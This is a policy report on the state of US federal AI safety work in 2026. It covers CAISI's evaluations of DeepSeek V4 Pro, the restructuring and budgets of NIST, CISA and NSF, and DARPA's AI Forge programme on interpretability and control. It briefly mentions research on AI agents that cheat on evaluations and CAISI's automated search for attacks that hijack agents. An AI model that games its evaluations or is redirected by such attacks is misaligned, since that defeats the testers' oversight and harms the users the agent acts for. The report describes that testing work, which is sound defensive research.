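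The presentation changed even more than the methods. In 2024 the American and British institutes had warned readers not to treat their findings as a judgement on whether Claude was safe to release. In 2025 Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The security results give some support to a warning about DeepSeek's models, but not about foreign AI in general, because DeepSeek made every foreign model tested. They also cover only particular models at one point in time. The cost result was the least robust because it depended on the choice of one American model, and it did not last.

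### DeepSeek V4 Pro

In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, another model that anyone can download, and published the results on 1 May. It concluded that V4 Pro was the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated but was about eight months behind the leading American models.

The eight-month figure comes from a method that psychologists developed for exams. If some students sit harder papers than others, their raw marks are not comparable. Item response theory solves this by estimating the ability of each student and the difficulty of each question together. CAISI (2026) treated models as students and benchmark tasks as questions. In the version it used, a model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

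p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty therefore solves it half the time. CAISI estimated θ for 35 models from 16 benchmarks, converted it to a scale on which each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a given task, and plotted the scores against release dates. V4 Pro scored 800, with a margin of error of 28 points, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 12, so GPT-5.5 would have a more than 90% chance of solving a task that V4 Pro had an even chance of solving. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old.

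CAISI ran V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five subjects:

| Benchmark | Subject | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cybersecurity | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| PortBench | Software | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| FrontierScience | Science | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | Abstract reasoning | 79% | 63% | 46% |
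| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Mathematics | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 99% | 94% | 96% |

Nearly all of the lag comes from three benchmarks: CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. On the other six, V4 Pro was within seven percentage points of GPT-5.5, and it beat Opus 4.6 on four of them. In DeepSeek's own report, which used different benchmarks, V4 Pro matched American models that were only two months old.

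CAISI's choice of tests may have made the Chinese model look worse. CAISI weighted the five subjects equally, so the single cybersecurity benchmark and the single reasoning benchmark counted heavily, and it estimated V4 Pro's cybersecurity score from only a sample of the tasks. Alternatively, DeepSeek's benchmarks may have made the model look better. Developers can train on public tests, deliberately or by accident, and the mathematics papers were so easy for all these models that their scores barely differed. PortBench, which asks a model to rewrite a command-line program in another language, is CAISI's own and unpublished, so no developer could have prepared for it. CAISI also committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results. The second explanation seems more likely, although a single number of months doesn't show how uneven the gap was.

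DeepSeek's V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks than GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model that met CAISI's criteria for a fair comparison. It cost between 53 per cent less and 41 per cent more, depending on the benchmark. CAISI published this seven months after the Commerce secretary had celebrated the opposite finding, which is decent evidence that its testers were still reporting what they measured.

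The published evaluation covered capability and cost, but not hijacking, jailbreaks or political content. It mainly assessed how far China had caught up, which is useful to know but not really a safety question.

### Agents and American models

CAISI's slides from March 2026 show the same emphasis. NIST listed five focus areas for the center: spreading the use of AI in the economy, shaping foreign conditions in favour of American AI, tracking competition with China, supporting secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries. The last included planned guidance on preventing distillation, in which a rival trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one.

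The slides also describe a good deal of work similar to the old institute's. Much of it concerned agents, and in 2026 CAISI grouped such work under an AI Agent Standards Initiative. CAISI asked the public how to secure agents, including how to limit and monitor deployed agents' access, and received about 400 submissions. It held a workshop to classify the ways agents use tools. Its staff built an imitation of Google's office software, filled it with thousands of realistic files, and wrote a program that searches for attacks by repeatedly altering the most successful ones. Standard security tests often make a model look safer than it is because they don't adapt as a real attacker would. CAISI also published research on agents that cheat on evaluations.

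The center drafted guidelines on automated evaluation and published others on statistics and on monitoring models after release. CAISI's slides do not list the 2024 draft guidance on misuse that Cruz had attacked, though this does not prove that CAISI abandoned it.

The slides list RAND, the think tank at the centre of the 2023 grants dispute, as a research partner, alongside the evaluator METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and several universities.

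On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing its total to five large American developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic. xAI's agreement was notable because Elon Musk's company had stayed out of the institute's consortium.

According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the agreements provide for tests before and after release. Developers often supply versions with weaker safeguards or none, so that testers can see what the underlying model can do. Specialists from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS taskforce. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, although Lutnick's announcement had mentioned only "unclassified evaluations". By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

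CAISI had also renegotiated its existing agreements to reflect the new instructions. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* identifies those agreements as the 2024 ones with OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST did not say which terms changed.

This suggests that the administration had not ended safety testing. Access to American models was wider than it had been under Biden, but the public saw less of the results. CAISI shares its findings with developers in confidence, and its two DeepSeek evaluations used American models mainly for comparison. Readers could learn that GPT-5.5 was far ahead of V4 Pro at cybersecurity tasks, but not whether CAISI thought that level of skill was dangerous. Later in 2026, officials halted some of the center's reports.

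### A narrower mandate and a new name

The June 2025 announcement changed both the name and the mandate. Lutnick removed a subject, limited the tests to security, and gave the office's work abroad a new purpose. By contrast, little besides the name changed when CAISI became CAISSI in the autumn of 2026. NIST kept the same six tasks almost word for word and replaced "AI" with "SI".

The cut was smaller than the new name suggested, because the institute had already spent most of its testing effort on security. The office mainly lost its broader safety mandate, which might have led it into subjects such as bias, misinformation or risks that nobody can yet demonstrate. Within two months, the Action Plan brought back some of the safety research, on interpretability and control.

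The office gained more work than it lost, with seventeen tasks, many of them about China. Because its team is small, time spent measuring DeepSeek's progress leaves less time for unreleased American models, which may be more capable and which nobody outside the companies developing them can test without an agreement. The new priorities can therefore narrow the office's mandate in practice if they arrive faster than new staff.

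## What happened to AI safety work at other agencies

President Biden's order of October 2023 gave AI safety work to several agencies besides NIST, and a few had begun such work earlier. The Trump administration abolished one of these bodies within seven weeks of taking office and cut the staff of another by about a third, but a computing programme created under the order kept growing.

### The Homeland Security board

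Biden's order required the secretary of homeland security to set up an AI Safety and Security Board to advise the department and the operators of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and water systems, on using AI safely. The department named more than 20 members in April 2024, including the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Nvidia. That November it published a voluntary framework, developed with the board, on what AI developers, cloud companies and infrastructure operators should each do. The board did not test models or award grants, and a committee of outside advisers costs a department very little.

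The board lost its members on 20 January 2025, the day President Trump revoked Biden's order. The acting secretary, Benjamine Huffman, dismissed every member of the department's advisory committees in one memo, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS terminates all advisory committee members*. Huffman said he was "eliminating the misuse of resources" and putting national security first. The Record's *Trump administration dismisses members of all DHS advisory panels, including CSRB* reported that the dismissals included the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board, which investigated major hacks.

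In a letter published by the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2025), a senator called the dismissals "brash and shortsighted" because the department had no replacements ready. The senator also pointed out that Congress had required by law some of the committees, such as a school safety board under a 2022 act.

That legal difference mattered when DHS's *Notice of Termination of Discretionary Federal Advisory Committees* (2025) abolished the AI board and seven other bodies, but not the school safety board, with effect from 7 March. The AI board, like the AI Safety Institute, existed only by executive decision. The department did not discuss AI and cited Executive Order 14217, in which Trump had asked his advisers for a list of unnecessary committees. The other seven bodies dealt with subjects such as tribal affairs, universities and data privacy, so hostility to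 AI safety was probably not the main reason for abolishing the board.

### CISA

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), also part of Homeland Security, suffered a much larger loss. Congress created it in 2018 to protect civilian federal networks and to help companies and local governments defend theirs. AI is a small part of its work, though it has published advice on building AI systems securely and deals with all kinds of attacks, including those that use AI.

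CISA has lost roughly a third of its workforce since the start of 2025 through buyouts and budget cuts, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026). The losses began with dismissals by the cost-cutting team DOGE. The Next Web's *Trump’s FY27 budget would cut $700M from CISA and kill election security* reported that the team fired scores of people who worked on election security, incident response and continuous monitoring. Some returned under a court order, but the agency then put them on paid leave. CISA also lost its red team, the group that attacks networks to find weaknesses before real intruders do.

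Most of those who left were senior career officials, according to the office of Sen. Mark R. Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee (2026). That makes the loss harder to repair than one would expect from the headcount alone. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) points out that the agency has also had no Senate-confirmed director since Trump took office.

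For fiscal 2027 the administration proposed cutting a further $707 million and as many as 766 full-time posts, which Axios described as another quarter of the staff. Some of those posts may already be empty. Published totals for the agency's budget differ. SiliconANGLE's *White House targets Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency with $707M budget cut* (2026) reports a drop of only $500 million, from about $2.9 billion to $2.4 billion, while The Next Web puts the budget at $2 billion after the cut. Congress has not approved the request.

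The White House budget office said the cut would return CISA to its core mission of protecting federal networks and critical infrastructure. It said the agency had been "more focused on censorship" than on that mission (SecurityWeek, *White House Seeks to Slash CISA Funding by $707 Million*). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had made a similar complaint when he renamed the AI Safety Institute. An unnamed source gave Axios a personal explanation, saying Trump still resented Chris Krebs, CISA's director in 2020, for calling that year's election the most secure ever held.

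Both explanations concern elections and speech, and they fit the programmes that SiliconANGLE lists as targets: election security, countering misinformation, and work with outside groups. None of these is an AI programme, so very little of the proposed cut would fall directly on AI safety. The staff losses of 2025, however, reached well beyond election work. An agency with fewer people to monitor networks and respond to incidents is less able to deal with an AI-assisted attack.

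By May 2026, CISA's acting director had told employees that the agency planned to hire more than 300 people for "mission critical" roles, Axios reported. In June, Trump gave CISA a role in setting up classified tests of AI models.

### The National Science Foundation's budget

The administration has asked Congress to cut the National Science Foundation (NSF) by more than half, but Congress has enacted nothing of the kind. These are the totals, from the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026) and from COSSA's *Analysis of the FY 2027 House CJS Appropriations Bill* (2026), written by an association that lobbies for social science:

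| NSF budget | Millions of dollars | Compared with fiscal 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2025, enacted | 9,060.0 | |
| Fiscal 2026, enacted | 8,750.0 | |
| Fiscal 2027, president's request | 3,963.2 | 54.7% lower |
| Fiscal 2027, House committee's bill | 7,000.0 | 20% lower |

NSF's enacted budget fell by $310 million, or 3.4 per cent, between fiscal 2025 and 2026. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)*, however, Trump cancelled $234 million of the 2025 money, which Congress had labelled as emergency funding for construction. The 2026 budget was therefore less than one per cent below what NSF could spend in 2025.

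The House committee's cut of $1.75 billion would be serious, but it has not become law, and COSSA thought the bill unlikely to pass as written. The committee also directed NSF to prioritize AI and quantum computing and encouraged research on AI's effects on society.

Grants can still be delayed after Congress appropriates the money. At a House hearing in July 2026, lawmakers asked Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, about nearly $1 billion in delayed NSF grants. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reports that Kratsios did not know the details but said NSF must be "more deliberative" about what it funds. NSF has also lost over 30 per cent of its staff, and Trump dismissed all 22 members of its governing board in April 2026. The House Science Committee found every seat still vacant in July.

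#### AI's share

The administration proposed a smaller percentage cut to AI than to most of NSF's other work. NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) would reduce AI spending from $965.2 million in the fiscal 2025 plan to $655.2 million, a cut of 32.1 per cent. Quantum research would lose 36.8 per cent, biotechnology 39.8 per cent, and advanced materials and manufacturing 69.6 per cent.

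The 32.1 per cent cut depends heavily on the year chosen for comparison. The administration had requested the same sum, $655.23 million, a year earlier. NSF's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, part of the fiscal 2026 request, compared it with the $635.65 million planned for fiscal 2024, which made it a 3 per cent increase. NSF still described its AI investments in October 2026 as "over $700 million each year", so the 2025 figure may be unusually high or may count more projects as AI.

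The 2026 request also shifted NSF's AI funding away from the computing directorate, which ran the agency's main AI safety programme. The directorate's AI funding fell from $342.2 million in the 2024 plan to $284.5 million in the request, while AI funding rose from $20 million to $50 million in biology and from about $2 million to $24 million in the geosciences. Biologists and geologists mostly use AI to study other things, so the change probably favours applications of AI over research on how AI systems behave. For fiscal 2027 the administration proposed cutting the computing directorate's whole budget by 63 per cent from the 2025 plan, to $346.3 million.

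Under the fiscal 2027 request, NSF expected to make about 2,100 research grants, compared with 5,800 under the 2025 plan, and to fund 7 per cent of proposals instead of 18 per cent. These cuts would be general, but a small field like AI safety, with few other funders, might have trouble absorbing them.

### Safe Learning-Enabled Systems

NSF's most explicit AI safety programme was Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, which it ran with two private funders, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. A learning-enabled system is a machine, such as a self-driving car, whose behaviour comes partly from training on data. Researchers had to find ways to make these systems withstand extreme events and to monitor them for unsafe behaviour, not just improve their average performance.

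Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to NSF, which passed the money on to researchers. NSF had published an open call for proposals, so the programme avoided the procedural complaint that House members made about NIST's planned research grants.

In one announcement, NSF awarded $10.9 million to 11 projects. Researchers at the University of Wisconsin-Madison set out to detect when a system receives data unlike its training data, since its answers are least reliable then. A Princeton team planned a supervisor that would monitor a robot's actions and intervene before it did something dangerous. A University of Virginia group planned to search for rare but realistic traffic situations that make driving software fail, then improve the software to prevent those failures from recurring.

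Most of the projects concerned robots, vehicles, power systems or general methods for controlling machines. Only two, one at Harvard and one at UCLA with the University of Illinois, focused clearly on systems that generate content. The programme therefore had little overlap with the AI Safety Institute's tests of whether AI models would help with weapons or hacking. Its $10.9 million, to be spent over several years, was only about 0.1 per cent of NSF's budget for a single year.

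The programme stopped taking applications a year before Trump took office, so his administration did not close it. NSF's call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), had only two deadlines, in May 2023 and January 2024, and NSF has since archived it. Some of the work continues. GrantEngine, a site that copies federal award records, lists a grant of up to $400,000 from the partnership, running until July 2027, for testing safety methods on small self-driving cars.

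NSF still lists the explainability and robustness of AI among the subjects it supports, but its larger recent awards went to other subjects. With Capital One and Intel, NSF announced $100 million for five AI research institutes and a central hub. The institutes study mental health, materials, education, drug development and how people work with AI. Some of this work may help make AI more reliable, but none of the five institutes is mainly about safety.

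### The National AI Research Resource

Training and testing large models takes more computing power than most universities can afford. The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which NSF has run as a pilot since 2024, gives researchers and students access to computers, data and software. It is not only a safety programme, but researchers studying how a large model fails need the same expensive equipment as those building one. Roll Call reported that Jay Obernolte, the Republican sponsor of a bill to make NAIRR permanent, worried that advanced research might otherwise happen only "behind closed doors" at large companies.

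The pilot did better than Americans for Responsible Innovation had expected in January 2025. The administration kept it in the fiscal 2026 request, and in September 2026 NSF set up an operations center that the University of California San Diego and the University of Texas at Austin will run together (Jamison 2026, *NSF Creates Operations Center for AI Research Resource*). The center is meant to widen access to computing power (Kelley 2026, *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure*).

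A month earlier, NSF had started a separate $100 million programme of regional AI computing hubs. The programme will begin with ten hubs and encourage them to connect with the national centers (Bennet 2026, *NSF Launches $100M Program to Expand Regional AI Research Infrastructure*). In June the House Science Committee voted 29 to 0 for Obernolte's bill.

This growth came while the administration was asking Congress to cut the computing directorate's 2027 funding for research infrastructure by 29 per cent from the 2025 plan. The cut is still a request, but if Congress agreed to it, the new hubs and the national resource would be competing for less money.

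### The Energy Department

Biden's order told the Energy Department to find out whether AI models could help someone develop nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. To judge whether a model's answer about a nuclear weapon is dangerous, a tester has to know secrets that AI companies do not have. The department's National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, began testing Anthropic's Claude for such risks in 2024. The department also opened an Office of Critical and Emerging Technologies in December 2023 to coordinate AI work across its laboratories.

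The testing seems to have continued, since the TRAINS taskforce, which includes the department, was still active in May 2026. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the department's own effort has grown or shrunk, because much of it is secret.

The position of the emerging technologies office is less clear. The department's largest AI effort is now the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by executive order in November 2025 and put under Darío Gil, the department's under secretary for science. The mission is meant to connect the government's supercomputers, laboratories and scientific data through AI, and to double the productivity of American research within a decade. The House Science Committee's account of the mission describes no role for the office.

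The Genesis Mission has grown quickly. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) reported 297 projects in the first year. Congress had already given the department $150 million in July 2025 to prepare scientific data for AI, and the nuclear security agency $115 million to speed up its missions with AI. In July 2026 Kratsios promised $5 billion for AI in science across the government. Kovac reported that the money would come from NSF, NASA and other agencies.

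Nearly all of this money is for using AI. A project that uses a model to design a battery may need the model to be reliable, but it doesn't test whether the model would help a terrorist. The growth of Genesis is therefore poor evidence that the department does more AI safety work than it did in 2024.

### Defence research on reliable AI

DARPA has the clearest new safety programme. In June 2026 it introduced AI Forge with NSF and the center to carry out the AI Action Plan's proposal for research on interpretability, control and resistance to attack. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) describes 15 research challenges in these subjects. The challenges on control include producing strong evidence that a model will stay within set limits and finding ways for people to keep control of more capable future systems.

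These are central problems of AI safety. DARPA justifies the work on national security grounds. Companies neglect some of the problems because solving them would not make money soon, but a commander or an intelligence analyst needs to know when a system can be trusted. DARPA (2026) also hopes that early public research will make it less risky for AI companies to invest in the same subjects.

DARPA and NSF designed the programme so that universities would do the research and companies would supply models and computing power. Officials from more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies helped to choose the challenges, which the programme will revise every six months. DARPA received nearly 130 responses when it asked universities what they could contribute.

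By late August 2026, AI Forge had 129 participating institutions but no active projects, according to GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, the website of its research forum. Granted AI, a company that helps applicants find grants, expected awards of about $750,000 to $3 million for projects of up to a year. Eleven awards of that size would total between $8 million and $33 million, so even a modest first round could match or exceed the $10.9 million that NSF awarded under Safe Learning-Enabled Systems.

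### Defence and energy compared with civilian work

The fiscal 2027 request would raise defence spending by 44 per cent to $1.5 trillion while cutting CISA, according to Security Management's *White House Budget Proposal Would Spike Spending for Defense*. Almost none of the defence increase relates to AI safety. R&D World reported that the Energy Department's Office of Science would lose $1.1 billion, but that its AI, quantum and fusion research would be protected. NIST would lose more than half its budget. Congress had not settled any of these budgets by the end of November 2026.

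The record so far is more mixed. CISA, a civilian agency, lost a third of its staff, while the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, largely escaped steep cuts, according to the Brennan Center. NSF's own safety programme had no new round after January 2024, and a defence agency leads AI Forge, the newest federal programme on similar problems. But NSF helped to design AI Forge, and university researchers will carry it out. The civilian NAIRR also grew.

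The move towards defence may affect which problems researchers study. Better methods for controlling AI or explaining its decisions could be useful almost anywhere. Teams trying to make home robots or power grids safer, as several NSF grantees were, may find it harder to justify their work to an intelligence agency.

| Body or programme | Position in late 2026 | How far the change concerned AI safety |
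|---|---|---|
| Homeland Security's AI Safety and Security Board | Abolished in March 2025 | Entirely an AI body, but one of eight that the department ended together |
| CISA | Shrunk by about a third; plans to hire over 300 people | Mostly general; weaker defence against AI-assisted attacks |
| NSF as a whole | Enacted budget slightly smaller; staff down by over 30% | General |
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | Closed to new applications; at least one grant continues | Entirely, but the last deadline was in January 2024 |
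| National AI Research Resource | Grown | Supports safety research among much else |
| Energy's emerging technologies office | Unclear | Unclear |
| Energy's classified testing | Continuing; size unknown | No known cut |
| Energy's Genesis Mission | New, with 297 projects | Little; mainly uses AI for science |
| Defense's AI Forge | New; no active projects by late August | Almost entirely, for national security purposes |

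## The 2026 and 2027 budgets: NIST shrinks while its AI center is to grow

Fiscal 2026 looks like a very good year for NIST. Congress raised its total appropriation from $1,157.0 million to $1,847.1 million, an increase of 60 per cent. Very little of the new money was for NIST's own work, however. These figures, in millions of dollars, come from slides that Gates and Szakal, the NIST officials in charge of its budget and planning, presented in June 2026:

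| | Fiscal 2025, enacted | Fiscal 2026, enacted | Fiscal 2027, request | Fiscal 2027, House committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST laboratories | 857.2 | 843.9 | 729.2 | 725.4 |
| Earmarks in the research account | 0 | 405.3 | 0 | 274.6 |
| Manufacturing Extension Partnership | 175.0 | 175.0 | 0 | 175.0 |
| Manufacturing USA | 37.0 | 37.0 | 37.0 | 37.0 |
| Repairs and maintenance | 87.8 | 128.0 | 87.8 | 87.8 |
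| Earmarks for outside construction | 0 | 257.9 | 0 | 0 |
| All of NIST | 1,157.0 | 1,847.1 | 854.0 | 1,299.8 |
| All of NIST, earmarks excluded | 1,157.0 | 1,183.9 | 854.0 | 1,025.2 |

### A large rise that was mostly earmarks

Earmarks made up $663.2 million, or 96 per cent, of the $690.1 million increase in fiscal 2026. The remaining $26.9 million is a $40.2 million increase for repairs minus a $13.3 million cut to the laboratories.

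Fiscal 2025 is also a poor year for comparison, because the full-year continuing resolution left NIST with no earmarks. Including earmarks, NIST's funding fell by a fifth in 2025, then rose in 2026 by more than twice the amount it had lost. Without earmarks, it was $1,157.0 million in both 2024 and 2025 and $1,183.9 million in 2026. Even NIST's supporters use the total with earmarks. In a letter that Americans for Responsible Innovation published in April 2026, House members wrote that Congress had appropriated $1.85 billion for the agency.

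The laboratories lost 1.5 per cent of their funding before inflation. NIST had expected rising costs to add $26.0 million to what the research account needed in fiscal 2025. If costs rose by a similar amount in 2026, the laboratories were nearly $40 million short of what they needed to maintain their existing work. In March 2026 Gates and Szakal listed the work that NIST would protect, including critical and emerging technologies (the budget heading that covers AI), cybersecurity and measurement services. The cuts would fall on the rest of the agency.

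The administration had requested a much smaller NIST budget for fiscal 2026, $831.9 million. The request cut $150.0 million from the laboratories and included no money for the Manufacturing Extension Partnership, a national network of centers that advise small manufacturers. Congress rejected both cuts. The House passed the final package by 397 votes to 28 and the Senate by 82 to 15. The White House supported the package, although Federal Budget IQ put the Commerce, Justice and Science part at $15 billion above the president's request.

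In the explanatory statement, Congress asked NIST to spend "no less than $55,000,000" on AI, with "up to $10,000,000" of that for CAISI. The minimum discouraged NIST from cutting AI spending to absorb part of that year's fall in laboratory funding. The ceiling discouraged large increases for CAISI, because a NIST director who wanted to triple the center's budget with money from other laboratories would have had to go against Congress's wording.

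### The request for fiscal 2027

In April 2026 the president asked Congress for $854.0 million for NIST, 53.8 per cent less than it had just received. Two thirds of the $993.1 million difference was earmarks, which the administration called "one-time" projects and did not ask to renew. The other $329.9 million would be cut from NIST's laboratories, buildings and manufacturing programmes. More than half of that, $175.0 million, would come from closing the Manufacturing Extension Partnership. The laboratories would lose $114.7 million, or 13.6 per cent, and repairs would lose the $40.2 million that Congress had added in 2026.

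The administration made an exception for AI, requesting $73.0 million for it at NIST, up from $56.0 million, according to the House Science Committee's briefing paper on the request for its July hearing. If AI gains $17.0 million while the laboratories as a whole lose $114.7 million, their other work must lose $131.7 million, a cut of 16.7 per cent.

NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* has a programme for critical and emerging technology, which covers AI, quantum science and biotechnology. Unlike AI, the other two would each lose about a third of their funding, with quantum falling by $28.0 million to $62.0 million and biotechnology by $19.0 million to $38.0 million. Gates and Szakal list both among the subjects NIST would "protect" in 2027, so the protection seems to be only relative. GovExec's *Cuts hit CISA, NIST and IRS in Trump’s FY27 budget* (2026) described the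 president's whole budget as boosting both AI and quantum research, but of the two, only AI would gain at NIST.

Even with the proposed increase, President Trump's request for AI at NIST is almost $10 million less than President Biden's request two years earlier, which would have raised AI funding to $82.7 million in fiscal 2025. The comparison is approximate because NIST has since reorganized its budget categories.

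### Why sources give $27 million and $28 million

Nearly all of the AI increase is for the center. Gates and Szakal show its budget rising from $11.0 million to $28.0 million. Other accounts give the higher figure as $27 million, and some give the starting figure as $10 million.

The $27 million and $28 million figures differ in how much of the $17.0 million increase they include. The House Science Committee divides the increase into $16.053 million to expand the center and $0.947 million of "adjustments" to the previous year's AI budget. Such adjustments usually cover things like pay rises. Adding $16.053 million to the center's $11 million gives $27 million. The NIST slides appear to add the whole $17.0 million, which gives $28 million. The lower figure is probably better, since the committee's paper connects only the $16.053 million with the center.

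NIST's starting figure for the center in 2026 is $11 million, although Congress allowed only up to $10 million. For AI as a whole, NIST counts $56.0 million, while Congress set a minimum of $55 million. The extra million is very likely the same money in both cases. NIST may have spent slightly more on AI than Congress required and assigned the difference to the center. Comparing Congress's $10 million with NIST's $28 million overstates the increase by about $2 million.

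About $11 million of the increase would pay for evaluating American and foreign AI systems, to find out what they can do, where they are vulnerable and whether they threaten national security. This is separate from the center's existing $11 million. Another $5 million, nearly a third of the increase, would pay for researching and publishing evaluations of frontier models and for "promoting frontier AI that protects free speech and American values", which reflects the administration's complaint about censorship.

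The request would also support 34 new AI posts. The center had about 30 people at the start of 2025, so it could roughly double in size if most of the posts went there. Its spending would grow more slowly than its appropriation, because in 2026 it also had temporary money from the Technology Modernization Fund. That money brought its 2026 total to about $15 million, and $27 million would be 80 per cent more.

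### The reasons for cutting NIST and for sparing AI

The administration justified its fiscal 2026 cuts to NIST partly by saying that the agency had funded awards "for the development of curricula that advance a radical climate agenda", MeriTalk reported. That may justify ending such awards, but it is an odd reason to cut $175.0 million from advice to small manufacturers or $150.0 million from laboratories that mainly do measurement work.

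The case for the 2027 cuts relied more on priorities. Gates and Szakal describe the laboratory request as protecting investments "aligned with the Administration’s priorities". The Manufacturing Extension Partnership's centers would have to operate on what NIST called "an entirely self-supporting basis", relying on state governments and customers for funding. NIST would lose the programme's 89 staff positions.

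In its fiscal 2027 budget, the administration also proposed $135 million more for shipbuilding and unmanned systems at the Commerce Department's weather and ocean agency, so saving money was not its only aim at the department. That increase is larger than the $114.7 million cut proposed for NIST's laboratories and about eight times the increase for the AI center. Funding seems to have depended on whether officials saw an agency's work as helping with trade, security or competition with China. General research on measurement is hard to justify on those grounds, even though much of industry uses it.

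The center's work fits those terms well. NIST's slides say the extra money would speed up AI innovation and the adoption of American AI abroad, and would help secure "America’s technological and marketplace dominance over foreign competitors". They also list testing, including for cybersecurity and for chemical and biological threats, and the study of Chinese models. NIST justifies all this by citing the AI Action Plan, which gave the center seventeen tasks in July 2025 but no money. The 2027 request was the administration's first chance to pay for them in a regular budget.

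The Institute for Progress points out that officials prepared the request before the release of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which were much better than earlier models at carrying out cyberattacks without human help. The administration therefore wanted to more than double the center's budget before it had an emergency to respond to, which suggests that it is committed to the center. The timing also suggests that the figure was already out of date when Congress received it.

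The plan to grow the center conflicts somewhat with the cuts to the rest of NIST, because the center borrows expertise from other parts of the agency, especially the Information Technology Laboratory, which had already lost nearly a quarter of its staff. The center would also share the agency's worn-out buildings. After annual operating costs of $53.8 million, the 2027 request leaves $34.0 million for all other repairs at NIST, including $4.0 million for roofs and outer walls and $5.5 million for emergencies.

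### The House and Senate bills

The bill that the House Appropriations Committee approved in May 2026 would give NIST $1,299.8 million, $445.8 million more than the president requested, but none of the increase would go to the agency's laboratories. They would receive $725.4 million, $3.8 million less than the president requested. The bill adds $274.6 million in earmarks and $175.0 million to save the Manufacturing Extension Partnership.

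COSSA wrote that the House bill cuts science agencies but "does not go as far as the President's budget request". That is true of NIST's total budget, but the committee accepted the cut to NIST's laboratory research almost exactly as proposed, while protecting the parts of the budget that reach members' own districts. The slides do not give a House figure for the center. NIST could still expand the center under such a bill, but only by making the deep cuts to other research that the administration had planned.

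The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published its Commerce, Justice and Science bill and an explanatory statement on 12 November, six months after the House. The Senate bill totals $81.1 billion, compared with $77.3 billion in the House bill (House Appropriations Committee, 2026). But the Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* gives NIST a total of only $1.1 billion.

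The Senate's bill could still leave NIST's laboratories better off than the House's if its $1.1 billion total contains few earmarks, because the House total without earmarks is $1,025.2 million. If the Senate also matched the House's $212.0 million for manufacturing programmes and $87.8 million for repairs, the research account would have about $800 million, give or take $50 million because the published total is rounded. That would probably still be a cut from 2026, though a smaller one than the House proposed.

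The Republican summary lists AI among the fields in which NIST's funding would keep the country at the forefront, but it does not mention the center. The introduction to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* is similarly general, supporting research on AI and quantum science "to enhance American competitiveness". These passages show political support for AI research at NIST, but they do not commit $27 million to testing models.

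### Another stopgap

The continuing resolution that began the fiscal year ran until 11 December 2026. *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*, by the advocacy group Stand Up for Science Foundation, described both the funding levels and the language protecting agencies from the administration as "unsettled" before the deadline. The group worried about the protective language because an administration that does not get the budget it wants can still delay the money or try to redirect it.

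On 8 December, Tom Cole, who chairs the House Appropriations Committee, proposed extending the deadline to 19 March 2027 (Cole 2026, *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520*). His amendment would fund Congress, military construction and veterans' programmes for the full year but keep NIST on stopgap funding.

The period from 1 October to 19 March is 170 days, nearly half the fiscal year. Over that period the center would receive about $4.7 million at the 2026 rate of $10 million a year, or $12.6 million at $27 million a year. These figures are as rough as those for the first stopgap, but the center could hardly fill 34 new posts by relying on money that might arrive in the spring.

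The center might even have to shrink. On its old appropriation, it would have about a third less to spend than the year before, unless some of the Technology Modernization Fund money is left over. Cole's amendment makes exceptions to the old rate for several programmes, including submarines and rural housing vouchers.

### How much the center would need

The most detailed public estimate comes from the Institute for Progress, which priced two versions of the center. A "limited" center would cost $26 million a year and would run basic evaluations, write baseline standards and give policymakers a clearer view of the main risks. An "equipped" center would cost $84 million and could do everything in the AI Action Plan that concerns readiness for advanced AI.

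The think tank sorted the tasks in the Action Plan and in Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's June 2025 announcement into four groups. It estimated how many people each group of tasks would need after talking to members of leading evaluation organizations and looking at staffing at comparable bodies such as Britain's institute. It put the cost of each technical employee at about $350,000 a year, based on a salary of $195,200, near the top of the ordinary federal scale, multiplied by 1.8 to cover benefits and NIST's other internal costs.

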